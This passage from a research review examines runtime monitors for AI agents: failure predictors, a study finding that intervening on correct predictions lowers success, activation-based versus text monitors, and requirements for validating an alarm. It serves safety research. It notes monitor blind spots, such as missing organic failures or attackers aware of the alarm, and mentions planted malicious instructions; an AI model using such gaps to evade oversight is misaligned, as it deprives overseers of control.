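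The lack of early warnings is partly due to the labels. In training, every point more than three steps before a failure counted as safe, so the monitor learned not to raise an alert there. Another version of the paper, which uses more WebArena runs, also reports a monitor trained to predict failure at any distance. That monitor flagged 65.7 per cent of failed runs before they ended, with an average of 40 per cent of the run remaining (counting missed failures as zero). The monitor trained to look three steps ahead flagged 51.4 per cent, with an average of 3.5 per cent remaining. However, the test tasks also appear in the training data, so the monitor, like the step-level success probes discussed earlier, may partly be recognising hard tasks.

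### When acting on a correct prediction makes things worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system acts on its predictions. They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to predict failure from an agent's trajectory, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

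The researchers tried both interventions, each with and without correcting the model's overconfidence. The table gives the success rate (%) with no intervention and with the best of these four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA (questions) | GAIA (assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
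| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.5 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

On the two benchmarks where agents succeed more often, no variant helped, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always fail, the interventions helped slightly.

To explain this, let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that turn into successes with it, and d the share of successes that turn into failures. The change in the success rate is

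pr − (1 − p)d

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). If an agent fails 40 per cent of the time and r and d are both 0.2, intervention gains 8 points and loses 12. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed about 89 per cent of the time, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. Intervention therefore helps if the failure rate is above 0.56 / 0.68 = 82 per cent, and it raised success by about 4.7 points in the pilot. In the full test, undoing actions raised it by only 2.1 points and warnings by 2.8.

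Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before any deployment. This is sensible, but the formula adds little to the pilot, because on the pilot's own tasks it only restates the difference in success rates. Chance also affects r and d. An agent that succeeds 11 per cent of the time will often fail when it repeats a task it has just completed, even without an intervention, so much of the 0.56 may be due to chance.

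The evidence that interruption itself does harm is stronger. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57 per cent when the system left the agent alone, 51 per cent when it acted on the model's predictions, and 49 per cent when it intervened equally often at random. No threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 brought success back to 57 per cent. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when an agent that had the right answer often abandoned it. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success would have risen by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11.

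These experiments concern ordinary failures, where each lost success cancels out a recovered one. An operator who wants to stop an agent from leaking passwords might accept many more interrupted tasks. Stopping the agent or asking a person is also a different intervention from telling it to try again.

### What a valid test would require

The table of detection rates includes two cases where Gao found that adding activations to the text monitor helped. In Models Under Pressure, it raised detection at the 5 per cent setting from 37.8 to 64.2 per cent. In LASR, it raised detection from 61.3 to 71.9 per cent and halved the false alarms. The LASR gain is more convincing because the text monitor there was stronger. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain remained when Gao left them out (62.3 to 70.7 per cent). Neither case involves an agent acting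 over several steps, and in AgentDojo adding activations didn't improve detection at either setting.

Justifying an alarm on a real agent would take far more runs than these studies had. To certify a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the operator would need at least 299 independent safe tasks, plus a separate set to check that the threshold still holds. Measuring a detection rate near 70 per cent to within 10 points would take about 80 unsafe tasks. If 1 per cent of tasks are unsafe, the operator would have to run about 8,000 tasks to get that many. Researchers could plant malicious instructions to get unsafe runs faster, but a monitor that catches planted attacks might miss failures that arise on their own.

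The test should report results separately for each website or tool, and compare the alarm with the best available text monitor at the same number of false alarms. The operator would have to repeat the calibration after changing the model or its tools, and test the alarm against attackers who know about it. To find out whether the alarm helps, the operator could act on a random half of the alarms and only record the rest, then compare how many tasks succeed and how many unsafe actions occur in each half. The recorded alarms should come from a sandbox, where an unsafe action that nobody stops does no damage.
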